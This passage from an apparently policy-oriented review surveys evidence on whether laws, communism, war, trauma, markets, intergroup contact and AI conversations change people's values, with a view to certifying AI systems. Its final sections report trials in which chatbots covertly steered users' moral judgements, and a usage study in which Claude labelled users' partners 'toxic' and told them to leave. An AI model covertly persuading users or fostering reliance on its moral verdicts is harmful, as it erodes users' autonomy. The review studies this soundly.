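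*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on sexual minority adults, describes four responses that theorists expect from such laws: backlash, greater legitimacy, polarisation, and no change because the law merely reflects existing opinion. The research it covers generally supports the legitimacy prediction. The finding about the 15 states matters more to a certifier than this general trend, because it means that the same law can have opposite effects in different places, so a test in one state would not support a certificate for all of them.

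### East and West Germans after reunification

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990 to see how about 40 years of communism had affected people's views. They found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism longer. The gap was closing, and they calculated that it would disappear within one to two generations.

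Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added 2017 data to the surveys of 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to name mainly or only the state. In 2017, 27 years after reunification, a gap remained and was closing more slowly than before. On support for the sick, it was 9.8 points, only 1.5 points narrower than in 2002. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gives 208 years for people who need care.

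A date two centuries away is too distant to take seriously, but the failure of the earlier forecast shows that early convergence was a poor guide to what came later. An issuer could not safely infer from a fast recovery in the first few years that the recovery would continue. The comparison group also changed. West Germans came to favour a larger role for the state between 1997 and 2017, so some of the narrowing came from their shift rather than from East Germans returning to the views they might otherwise have held.

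Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also followed 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Among them, the gap narrowed significantly on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002, and on none after that. Most of the later convergence in the population came from younger Germans replacing older ones, as in the hypothetical town described earlier.

Some of the effect reached people who had never lived under communism. Among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with a parent from the East were more likely to see the state as responsible for families and old people. The difference was not significant on the other three questions. Once the researchers accounted for the parents, being born in the East made no detectable difference to any answer. The sample was small, with fewer than 900 people, but the results suggest that parents mattered more than surroundings. An AI system's influence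 on its users' children would not show within the five years that an EU certificate for the system can last.

The original gap between East and West Germans was large. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) uses the same five questions to compare immigrants in Germany with West Germans. On every question, East Germans in 1997 differed more from West Germans than Turkish immigrants did.

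Critics of this natural experiment point out that East and West already differed before the division, and that the people who left the East before 1961 were not a random selection. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap is widest among the old, who spent longest under the two systems. But selective departure could also explain this pattern, because older East Germans were the ones who could have left before the Berlin Wall went up. If those who disliked the system had left, those who stayed would have been more favourable to the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind. The convergence within individuals after reunification is better evidence, since departures decades earlier cannot easily explain why the same people changed their answers between 1997 and 2002.

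Some of what looks like a legacy of communism may be a response to reunification. The first survey took place seven years into a painful transition, and allowing for regional unemployment reduces the gap but does not remove it. *How to explain the German East–West divide* (2026) reports that East and West Germans now agree about the legitimacy of democracy in general, but East Germans are still less satisfied with how it works. Researchers commonly attribute this dissatisfaction to East Germans' feeling that they have been disadvantaged as a group.

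NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* gives two possible explanations from Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln. Schools may have indoctrinated East Germans, or people may have got used to a large state. A process guarantee would depend on which explanation is correct, and the survey answers do not show which.

### War and cooperation

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 16 studies of people who had lived through wars, comparing those with more and less exposure to violence, often within the same village. On average, those with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an overall index of cooperation. They took on more leadership in their communities and behaved more generously in experimental games, but their stated trust in others was no higher.

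In Sierra Leone, researchers surveyed more than 10,000 households three to five years after the civil war, and 44% reported that a member had died in it. People from households with direct experience of the violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. In Burundi, Voors and colleagues (2012) asked 287 household heads to divide money between themselves and an anonymous neighbour. Four to six years after the violence, those who had experienced it, or whose community had been attacked, gave more and were more active in local organisations.

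Attackers do not choose their victims at random. They may target prominent families, who may already have been more active in the community, and the least cooperative people may be the most likely to flee and not return. The original researchers tried to account for this with village comparisons and pre-war information, and Bauer and colleagues found fairly similar effects across methods. Several of these reviewers had also carried out studies in the review, so independent tests are especially useful. Because everyone in a given country lived through the same war, comparing more and less exposed people cannot show what the war did to society as a whole.

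The greater generosity was mainly towards people's own group. In experimental games, exposure to violence raised cooperation with members of the same village, class or ethnic group by about 0.25 standard deviations, but with outsiders by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. Only four estimates dealt with outsiders, compared with twelve for the in-group. Among young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those with more exposure gave more to their team-mates but no more to their opponents, and they collected more yellow and red cards. In Schwartz's terms, this looks like more benevolence without more universalism. Anyone certifying values by the standard of "no decline in cooperation" would conclude that the footballers had improved.

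Where neighbours had fought each other, the result could reverse. In Tajikistan, people with more exposure to the civil war trusted others in their village less, especially where opposing groups lived side by side. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) lists further exceptions. Uzbek victims of violence in Kyrgyzstan cooperated less with both their own group and others, and Ugandan caregivers who had experienced violence contributed less to a common fund.

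Recent natural experiments are less encouraging than the 2016 review. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* reports that serving where there was armed conflict did little to increase Turkish conscripts' social or political participation, but made them more hostile to minorities and more opposed to peaceful ways of ending conflict. In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler found that people exposed to armed conflict donated as much as others to their own group but less to outsiders. Their design separates the effect on the individual from changes in the surrounding society, which the village studies could not do.

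These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the gap between how people treated their in-group and outsiders grew in both the older studies and the newer donation study. In the older studies, generosity rose towards the in-group and stayed flat towards outsiders, while in the donation study it stayed flat towards the in-group and fell towards outsiders. The Kyrgyz case does not fit this pattern. According to PoliSciData, Joan Barceló's meta-analysis of 172 studies from more than 50 countries finds mixed effects on political engagement, generosity and trust. An issuer that knew only that a population had been through a war therefore could not predict even the direction of change.

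The effects seem to last. Across the studies that Bauer and colleagues reanalysed, the effect was no smaller a decade after the fighting than within a few years of it. This compares different wars, so it is weaker evidence than following the same survivors would be, but it gives no support to the idea that people return to their old values.

It is also unclear whether their values changed. War destroys savings and makes neighbours more important as insurance, so a selfish person might join more local groups too. Anonymous one-off games largely remove that motive, because the recipient can't repay the gift, and the effects in those games were among the clearest. This suggests that what people care about did change, though someone who has learned to depend on her neighbours may keep the habit of generosity even when she gains nothing from it.

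### Growth after trauma, as reported and as measured

Survivors of accidents, rape and other traumas sometimes say that the experience changed their priorities for the better. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth. Bauer and colleagues mention survivors who report valuing life more, having closer relationships, and seeing new possibilities. Others develop depression or distress, and an important minority of war victims suffer for many years. The same kind of event can thus lead to a change that one person welcomes and to lasting harm in another. (Whether welcoming a change makes it acceptable is a separate question.)

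People can sincerely report growth that ratings taken before and after an event do not show. For example, a woman might rate the importance of her family at 8 out of 10 before a serious accident and again a year later. If she now remembers her earlier rating as 6, she will report two points of growth, although her rating did not change. She may misremember because it comforts her to think that something good came of the accident, or because the old priority feels more vivid now. People can also overlook real change when their values shift so gradually that they come to think they always held the new ones.

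Measuring growth after trauma properly requires ratings from before it, which researchers seldom have because they can't predict who will be traumatized. The research that Bauer and colleagues describe consists largely of case studies. Long-running panels can help because some members will suffer a trauma between surveys, but those members need a comparison group, since people's priorities also shift in ordinary years. In the personality data that Quoidbach and colleagues used, remembered change closely matched actual change on average. This is some reason to trust memory, but the data didn't cover values or focus on traumatic periods, and large individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

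An issuer would have the same problem if it asked people afterwards whether a school, a law or an AI system had improved their values. The answers would show whether people were content with who they had become, which is worth knowing, but not how much their values had changed. To measure that, the issuer would need to have recorded their values before the influence began.

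## Market experiments: whether trade and payment change values

Most people buy, sell or work for pay nearly every day, and scholars have long disagreed about what this does to them. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, trace one side of the argument to Adam Smith, who thought that markets civilise the people who trade in them. Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen, by contrast, expected markets to alienate people and make them dishonest. Today, some economists credit markets with reducing violence and building trust, while others blame competition for child labour, tax evasion and corruption.

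The claim that markets change values can mean three things. Suppose a woman who used to give her neighbours free lifts starts selling lifts through an app. She may bargain hard on the app but stay generous everywhere else, so that only her behaviour inside the market changes. Her view of one good may change, so that she thinks even friends should pay for lifts but still cooks for sick neighbours for free. Or she may come to care less about helping people in general, which would be a lasting change in her as a person. Only this last change is clearly a change of values, and it is the hardest to show because researchers would have to observe her away from the app and long afterwards.

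### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the child. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

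| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled at the centres with the fine and fell slightly at the others, so the fine apparently caused about nine extra late pick-ups per centre per week. Removing it did not bring the number back down.

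One explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and felt they should not exploit her patience. Once lateness had a price, waiting became a service they could buy as often as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why it stayed high when the fine ended.

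The rival explanation is that parents only learned how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they could not know what would happen if they came late too often, and the owner might even have excluded their child. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. They tested this by coming late more often over three or four weeks, and they still knew the consequences were mild after the fine was removed. This explains both the rise in lateness and its persistence without any change in what parents cared about, much as the fixed-tastes thesis would predict.

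Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not refute either account. The gradual rise fits the second one well, but another of their experiments supports the first. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer. That group did worse than people who were offered only the flat fee, and fear of punishment cannot explain the difference.

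Even if the fine changed what lateness meant to parents, the study shows a change only in how they viewed one good, the teacher's time after four o'clock. The researchers did not check whether these parents became less considerate towards anyone else, and they stopped counting late pickups four weeks after the fine ended.

Economists use the term "crowding out" when payment displaces a moral or personal motive. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reviews some well-known examples. In early studies of students, moderate payments reduced the amount of blood they offered to give, while larger payments raised it again. Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation.

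But fines do not always backfire. Deschamps and Pénin report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child. The drop fits both explanations of the Haifa result, because parents in Asnières had less reason to see the fine as a price and knew that something worse could follow. The figures compare one year with the next in a single town, so other causes may have contributed.

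Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. But these drivers already faced a fine, so they learned little new from the increase about what kind of offence running a red light was. The Haifa result may apply mainly when a small fine is introduced where there was none.

### The price of a mouse

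In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. In one version, each person chose alone between receiving €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. In another, a "buyer" and a "seller" bargained over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. The deaths were real, although the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed. Of the people who chose alone, 45.9% took the money. In the bargaining version, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

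*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, a 2013 release from the University of Bonn, reports the researchers' explanation that traders can share the guilt and, in a large market, can tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they refused. Trading made little difference for goods with no moral significance.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that Falk and Szech reversed the labels. Most shoppers take or leave a fixed price, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate, so the people who decided alone were in the more typical market. Breyer and Weimann also point out that almost the same share of mice died in both versions, 45.9% and 47.7%.

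Equal death rates do not show equal willingness, though, because a deal needs two people's consent. Falk and Szech argue that if 45.9% of individuals would accept €10, both members of a pair would do so only 21.1% of the time. Breyer and Weimann reply that this benchmark is too low, since someone who would take €5 can strike a deal with someone who insists on €15. They are right, but this means only that the correct benchmark is somewhere above 21.1%, so the death rates alone can't show whether willingness differed.

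A more serious problem is that people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in pairs, and others decided alone how to respond to each possible split. In both groups, some students did this once and others over ten rounds. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

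| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Bargaining | 42% | 75% | 57% |

The figure was 41% for one round alone and 75% for ten rounds of bargaining, close to Falk and Szech's result. But when the number of rounds was the same, bargaining made no significant difference.

Much of the apparent effect of repetition comes from counting each person's lowest price. Someone who takes the money at random in a fifth of all rounds has an 89% chance of taking it at least once in ten rounds. Using the median price removes much of this distortion, but the share is still higher than in a single round, so repetition probably had some real effect. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another. A certifier who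 tested people repeatedly and recorded their worst result would find moral decline even in people who were just inconsistent, like many participants in the kidney study.

The mouse experiment shows at most that people behave differently inside a market, and the Zurich results make even that doubtful. Bartling and colleagues claim only that these data do not show that markets erode moral values, and they do not rule it out.

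### Forty-five answers to one question

One experiment can mislead because of how its designers turned a broad question into a task. Huber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs, randomly assigning 18,123 people among them. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people did a task on screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competitive version, the person who did best at the task out of 25 won £10.

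In the pooled results from all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 47th percentile. When the researchers split the designs by other teams' quality ratings, they found some evidence of this decline in the lower-rated half but none in the higher-rated half.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten such designs. Even with unlimited participants, the result of one randomly chosen design could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.415 to 0.246. An issuer certifying that an AI system does not make its users less honest would therefore do better to run ten modest tests with different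 designs than one very large test.

Competition may also affect only some people. One team reported in The Conversation (2023) that the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and nobody had yet replicated it.

These experiments measured behaviour during a short contest between strangers or soon after it. They provide evidence that competition changes behaviour slightly, but competition is only one part of a market. They cannot show how forty years in a competitive job affects a person.

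### Living with markets

To study longer exposure to markets, researchers have to leave the laboratory. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) describes games that 2,148 people in 15 populations played for money, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of Missouri. In the simplest game, one player divided a day's wages with an anonymous stranger, who had no say. The researchers measured a community's market integration by the share of its calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share was zero among the Hadza and 100% in Missouri.

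People in more market-integrated communities made fairer offers. In the simplest game, average offers ranged from 26% to 47% of the money, and they were about 3.4 percentage points higher where the share of calories people bought was 20 points higher. The Au of Papua New Guinea were one exception, buying only 1% of their calories but making relatively high offers.

This appears to support Smith, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Trade with strangers is easier where people already treat strangers fairly, so fairness may have encouraged markets as well as resulted from them. Henrich and colleagues think the two developed together. They also think cash and anonymity led players to follow their local norms for dealing with strangers, so a low offer might come from someone who is very generous to relatives. Players could not be punished for low offers in the simplest game, so their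 offers there suggest that many had adopted the norm as their own. The study provides evidence of a lasting difference between communities in how people treat strangers, but it did not follow anyone as their community joined the market.

*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) has much better evidence on causation. In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland near Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it had private owners. After a law expropriated the land, some owners accepted compensation, and the squatters on their land eventually received legal titles. Other owners went to court, and most of the squatters on their land still had no titles more than twenty years later. So whether a family got a title depended on the owner's decision, which the squatters could not have foreseen.

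In a 2003 survey, 44% of squatters with land titles said people can succeed on their own, without the support of a large group, compared with 32% of those without titles. Squatters with titles were also more likely to think money important for happiness (67% compared with 49%) and to think that one can trust other people (41% compared with 30%). Titles made no significant difference to the belief that effort pays. On an index of all four answers, squatters with titles were about as pro-market as the general population of Buenos Aires, though much poorer. The version published in 2007, *The Formation of Beliefs*, also reports more materialist and individualist beliefs among the squatters who got titles.

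These results fit both old theses, because owning land made people more trusting and also more materialistic. But Di Tella and colleagues distinguish beliefs about how the world works from values about how it ought to work, and most of their questions concern beliefs. Someone who owns her house may need her neighbours' support less, and her answers may simply reflect that. The question about money and happiness comes closest to measuring a value.

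The difference remained more than a decade after most of the title-holders had received their titles, so this is the best evidence here for a lasting change in people. However, they still had their titles, so the survey cannot show whether their views would have lasted if they had lost them. Such answers may also be fairly easy to change. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* found that exposing people to propaganda almost cancelled the effect of experience on their beliefs.

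### When the rules change after the certificate

A certificate about values will often outlast the economic conditions in which the issuer tested them. Suppose an AI system matches volunteer drivers with old people who need lifts, and an issuer certifies that using it leaves the volunteers' benevolence unchanged. A year later, the operator starts paying drivers €3 a lift. The software is the same, so a rule that required reporting only software changes would not trigger a new assessment.

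The effect of payment on the certificate depends on what changes in the drivers. If they bargain over paid lifts but are otherwise as generous as before, the statement about their values is still true, though it no longer predicts who will drive for free. If they come to see lifts as something to sell, their general benevolence score may not change, and the free lifts may not return when the payments stop. If they come to care less about other people, the certificate is false, but the issuer will discover this only by testing them again.

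The certificate would therefore have to state who pays whom, whether users compete, and whether they decide alone or by bargaining. Any change in these terms should prompt a new assessment, even a return to the original ones, because parents in Haifa picked up their children late from day care more often once they were fined for it, and continued to do so after the fine ended.

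## Trials and usage records: contact with unfamiliar people and with AI systems

People also change by talking to others. Researchers can study this with unusual precision because they can randomly assign people to meet a stranger or talk to an AI system. Decades of trials of contact between people provide a baseline for judging how much a conversation with an AI might change someone and how far the change might spread.

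### Contact between people

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups meet as equals, cooperate towards common goals and have the support of the authorities. A 2006 review of more than 500 studies concluded that contact does generally reduce prejudice. But only 5% of those studies assigned people to contact at random. In the rest, people who were less prejudiced to begin with may have sought out more contact.

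*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) includes only trials that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. None of the 27 trials that qualified tested interracial contact among people over 25. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) notes that contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations in these trials, but by only 0.016 in the three with an analysis plan written in advance. Such a plan makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

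Lowe then collected 41 trials, with 39,623 participants, whose researchers had registered their main outcomes beforehand. Contact on its own improved attitudes and behaviour towards the other group by 0.08 standard deviations, roughly like raising the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. The effect was weaker for the group as a whole than for the individuals people had met.

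In a 2020 trial in Iraq, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams with Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Outside the league, however, they were hardly more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul.

A trial can also mislead if it has the wrong comparison group. Paluck and colleagues describe a trial in Nigeria in which Scacco and Warren assigned young Christian and Muslim men to 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with one religion only. The men in mixed classes discriminated less than the men in single-religion classes. Without a third group that took no class, this would have looked like a benefit of contact. Compared with that group, the men in single-religion classes discriminated more, which accounts for the difference.

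Prejudice is an attitude rather than a value. If a football player likes his Muslim teammates, there would be reason to think universalism had become more important to him only if he came to care more about Muslims he has never met. People who change their minds while talking to an AI may likewise have changed an attitude without changing a value.

### Three trials of conversation with AI

An AI system that gives no advice can still shift what people consider important, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from an online forum, one after another. In one, a person has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated how much they resembled the people described in 19 short portraits, a standard way of measuring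 Schwartz's values.

Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues summed up each person's answers in one score:

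personal focus = importance of openness to change and self-enhancement − importance of conservation and self-transcendence

On ratings from 1 to 6, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more after a conversation than after reading, a difference of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (d). All three models moved people in much the same direction. The rise came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People did not report a comparable fall in their concern for others (self-transcendence, which covers benevolence and universalism).

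On the next dilemma, which participants considered without AI, the difference between the AI users and the reading group was close to zero, but the AI users had not necessarily returned to their starting scores. Between the second and third questionnaires, their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the reading group's rose by 0.11, so about a third of the convergence came from the reading group. If working through such dilemmas shifts everyone towards personal focus, the reading group is the right comparison and the AI's effect had disappeared. An issuer who tested only the AI users would have reached a different conclusion.

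The trial cannot show what about the conversation changed people's views. Talking took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and spending more time on a career dilemma may itself lead people to think careers matter more.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to follow deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. They set up another to follow utilitarian principles, on which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more on their own.

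Someone who rejects a harmful act may do so on principle or because it brings too little benefit. To tell these apart, half the dilemmas describe a harmful act that brings a large benefit and half a similar act that brings little. The method then calculates two scores:

U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − U)

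U measures how far consequences decide a person's answers, and D measures how often the person rejects harm when consequences don't decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and five of the ten high-benefit ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. Someone who rejects all the low-benefit harms and none of the high-benefit ones has a U of 1. Calculating D would then require dividing by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude such participants. The average scores in the table have been rescaled, so some are negative.

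| | Before | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological AI | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian AI | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological AI | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian AI | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each AI raised the score that matched its principles. After two weeks, 72 to 81% of the rise remained, and the two groups still differed by d = 0.53 on the deontological score and d = 0.73 on the utilitarian score.

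Everyone in this study talked to an AI, so it does not show how two weeks and three rounds of the same dilemmas would have affected people without one. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups and both groups had the same practice, so the lasting gap between them is good evidence that it mattered which principles the AI followed. The gap is weaker evidence of how far either group ended up from where it would otherwise have been, and a certificate for one of the models would need evidence of that distance. The Nigerian classes show how easily a gap between two groups can be attributed to a change in the wrong group.

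Lyu and colleagues added an untreated group in a second study of 274 people. Right after the conversations, users of the deontological AI scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than untreated people on the deontological score and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian score. Users of the utilitarian AI scored 0.67 higher than untreated people on the utilitarian score and about the same on the deontological score. Both models had an immediate effect, but this study had no follow-up.

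The study did test whether the effect spread, by asking participants to rate 11 proposed laws that the conversations hadn't covered, including laws on abortion rights, a ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that stronger deontological inclinations made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. That would be a much wider effect than contact between people usually has. But the estimate relies on a statistical link between moral scores and willingness to vote for the laws, so something else that the conversations changed could explain it. Participants also rated the laws in the same session, so nobody knows whether this effect would have lasted beyond that day.

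In the third trial, the AI tried to move people away from their initial judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and, without revealing its aim, tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

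Ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had ratings in this group. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can change moral judgements in either direction, and that the effect grew over time.

Part of the later effect may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a woman's average rating of an event is 5, but on a given day she answers 4 or 6 with equal chance. If she answers 6, the chatbot tries to lower her rating, and if she answers 4, it tries to raise it. Two weeks later her answer is still 5 on average, so on average she appears to have moved one point in the chatbot's direction, even if the conversation had no effect.

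To check for this, Teng and colleagues divided the control events into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of chat, so the immediate effect looks real, although people can easily remember a number they gave five minutes earlier. By the follow-up, the highly rated control events had also fallen (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the persuaded events and these control events shrank. Comparing how far persuaded and control events with similar first ratings had moved by the end of the two weeks would settle the matter, but Teng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

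The overall index of persuasion has a related fault. It counts every move in the chatbot's direction as positive for persuaded events, so moves towards the middle add up whether they start from above or below. For control events, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so moves towards the middle cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore produce a difference between persuaded and control events even without persuasion.

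The design also cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussing the event, because the starting rating nearly always determined which way the chatbot argued. Thinking about an event for five minutes might make anyone's rating more moderate. Assigning the direction at random would have solved both problems.

### Why two effects lasted and one faded

| | Rahman and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, first study | Teng and colleagues |
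|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI | Help people think, recommend nothing | Follow one moral theory | Move the rating in a set direction |
| What people answered | General value questions | Verdicts on dilemmas | Verdicts on everyday events |
| Questions at the last test | New dilemma, new portraits | The same 20 dilemmas | The same eight events |
| Time of the last test | One task later | Two weeks later | Two weeks later |
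| Comparison | People who read an AI text | People who used the other model | Events that the AI did not discuss |
| Result at the last test | Near zero | d = 0.53 and 0.73 | Still shifted, by an uncertain amount |

These trials differ in many ways, so nobody can be sure which difference mattered. The AI's instructions are a plausible cause. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments, without AI, in which researchers deliberately tried to change particular values. In one of these, a 30-minute session still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The effect in Rahman's trial may have faded quickly because the trial did not aim to change people's general values.

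Despite the word "values" in its title, Teng's study measured moral judgements, which may also be easier to change than values. One good argument about nepotism might be enough to change someone's view of the manager. In the trial, the change did not reliably carry over even to judgements of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved for the same events. On the overall index, the conversation had an immediate effect on punishment judgements, but that effect was gone two weeks later.

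People who have argued through a dilemma with an AI may also simply remember their conclusion two weeks later and repeat it. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, and describe the result as internalisation. That may be too generous, since people remember discussing a vivid dilemma better than ticking a box on a form. A remembered conclusion is still a lasting effect, but a narrow one, like the goodwill that stayed inside the Iraqi football league. The researchers would have had to ask people about new dilemmas to find out whether they had adopted the principle behind their conclusion.

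One trial could test all three explanations. Researchers would randomly give the AI neutral or persuasive instructions, and two weeks later ask every participant about old cases, new cases and general values. An issuer should care most about the answers on new cases and general values, because values by definition apply across situations.

The effects in all three trials were larger than Lowe's average for contact between people. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's relative effect, because most of the contact trials measured their outcomes after a delay, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects. Rahman's and Lyu's teams registered their plans in advance, which makes their results more credible than those of Teng's smaller trial. The conversations were very short compared with the months or years that many people now spend talking to these systems.

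The effect that faded in Rahman's trial may still have left a change behind. People who had talked to an AI later differed less from each other than the reading group did in how sharply they distinguished important values from unimportant ones, though they did not become more alike in which values they put first. An issuer who checked only whether the average had returned to normal would have missed this change.

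### Influence in everyday conversations

A trial shows what an AI can do in a conversation that researchers have arranged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary use instead, using AI models to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this is partly a company's study of its own product and lacks the independence that a certificate requires.

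Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning it does not fit the person's own values. For example, someone who thinks a forest is important might be pressured, without noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Conversations seldom reveal what a person valued beforehand, so the researchers instead measured the potential for distortion by how far users handed their moral judgements over to the AI. Anthropic published the approximate rates in its own summary.

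| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day to illustrate the scale of AI use. At that volume, the severe rate would mean about 48,000 conversations a day.

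Many of these users asked whether they or someone close to them had behaved badly, with questions such as "am I wrong". Claude called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative", or told the users to leave. Users seldom objected, and Claude didn't need to push them because they had asked for a verdict. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

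These rates are rough. Over 95% of the AI's classifications were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, including "none". A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first round of screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on.

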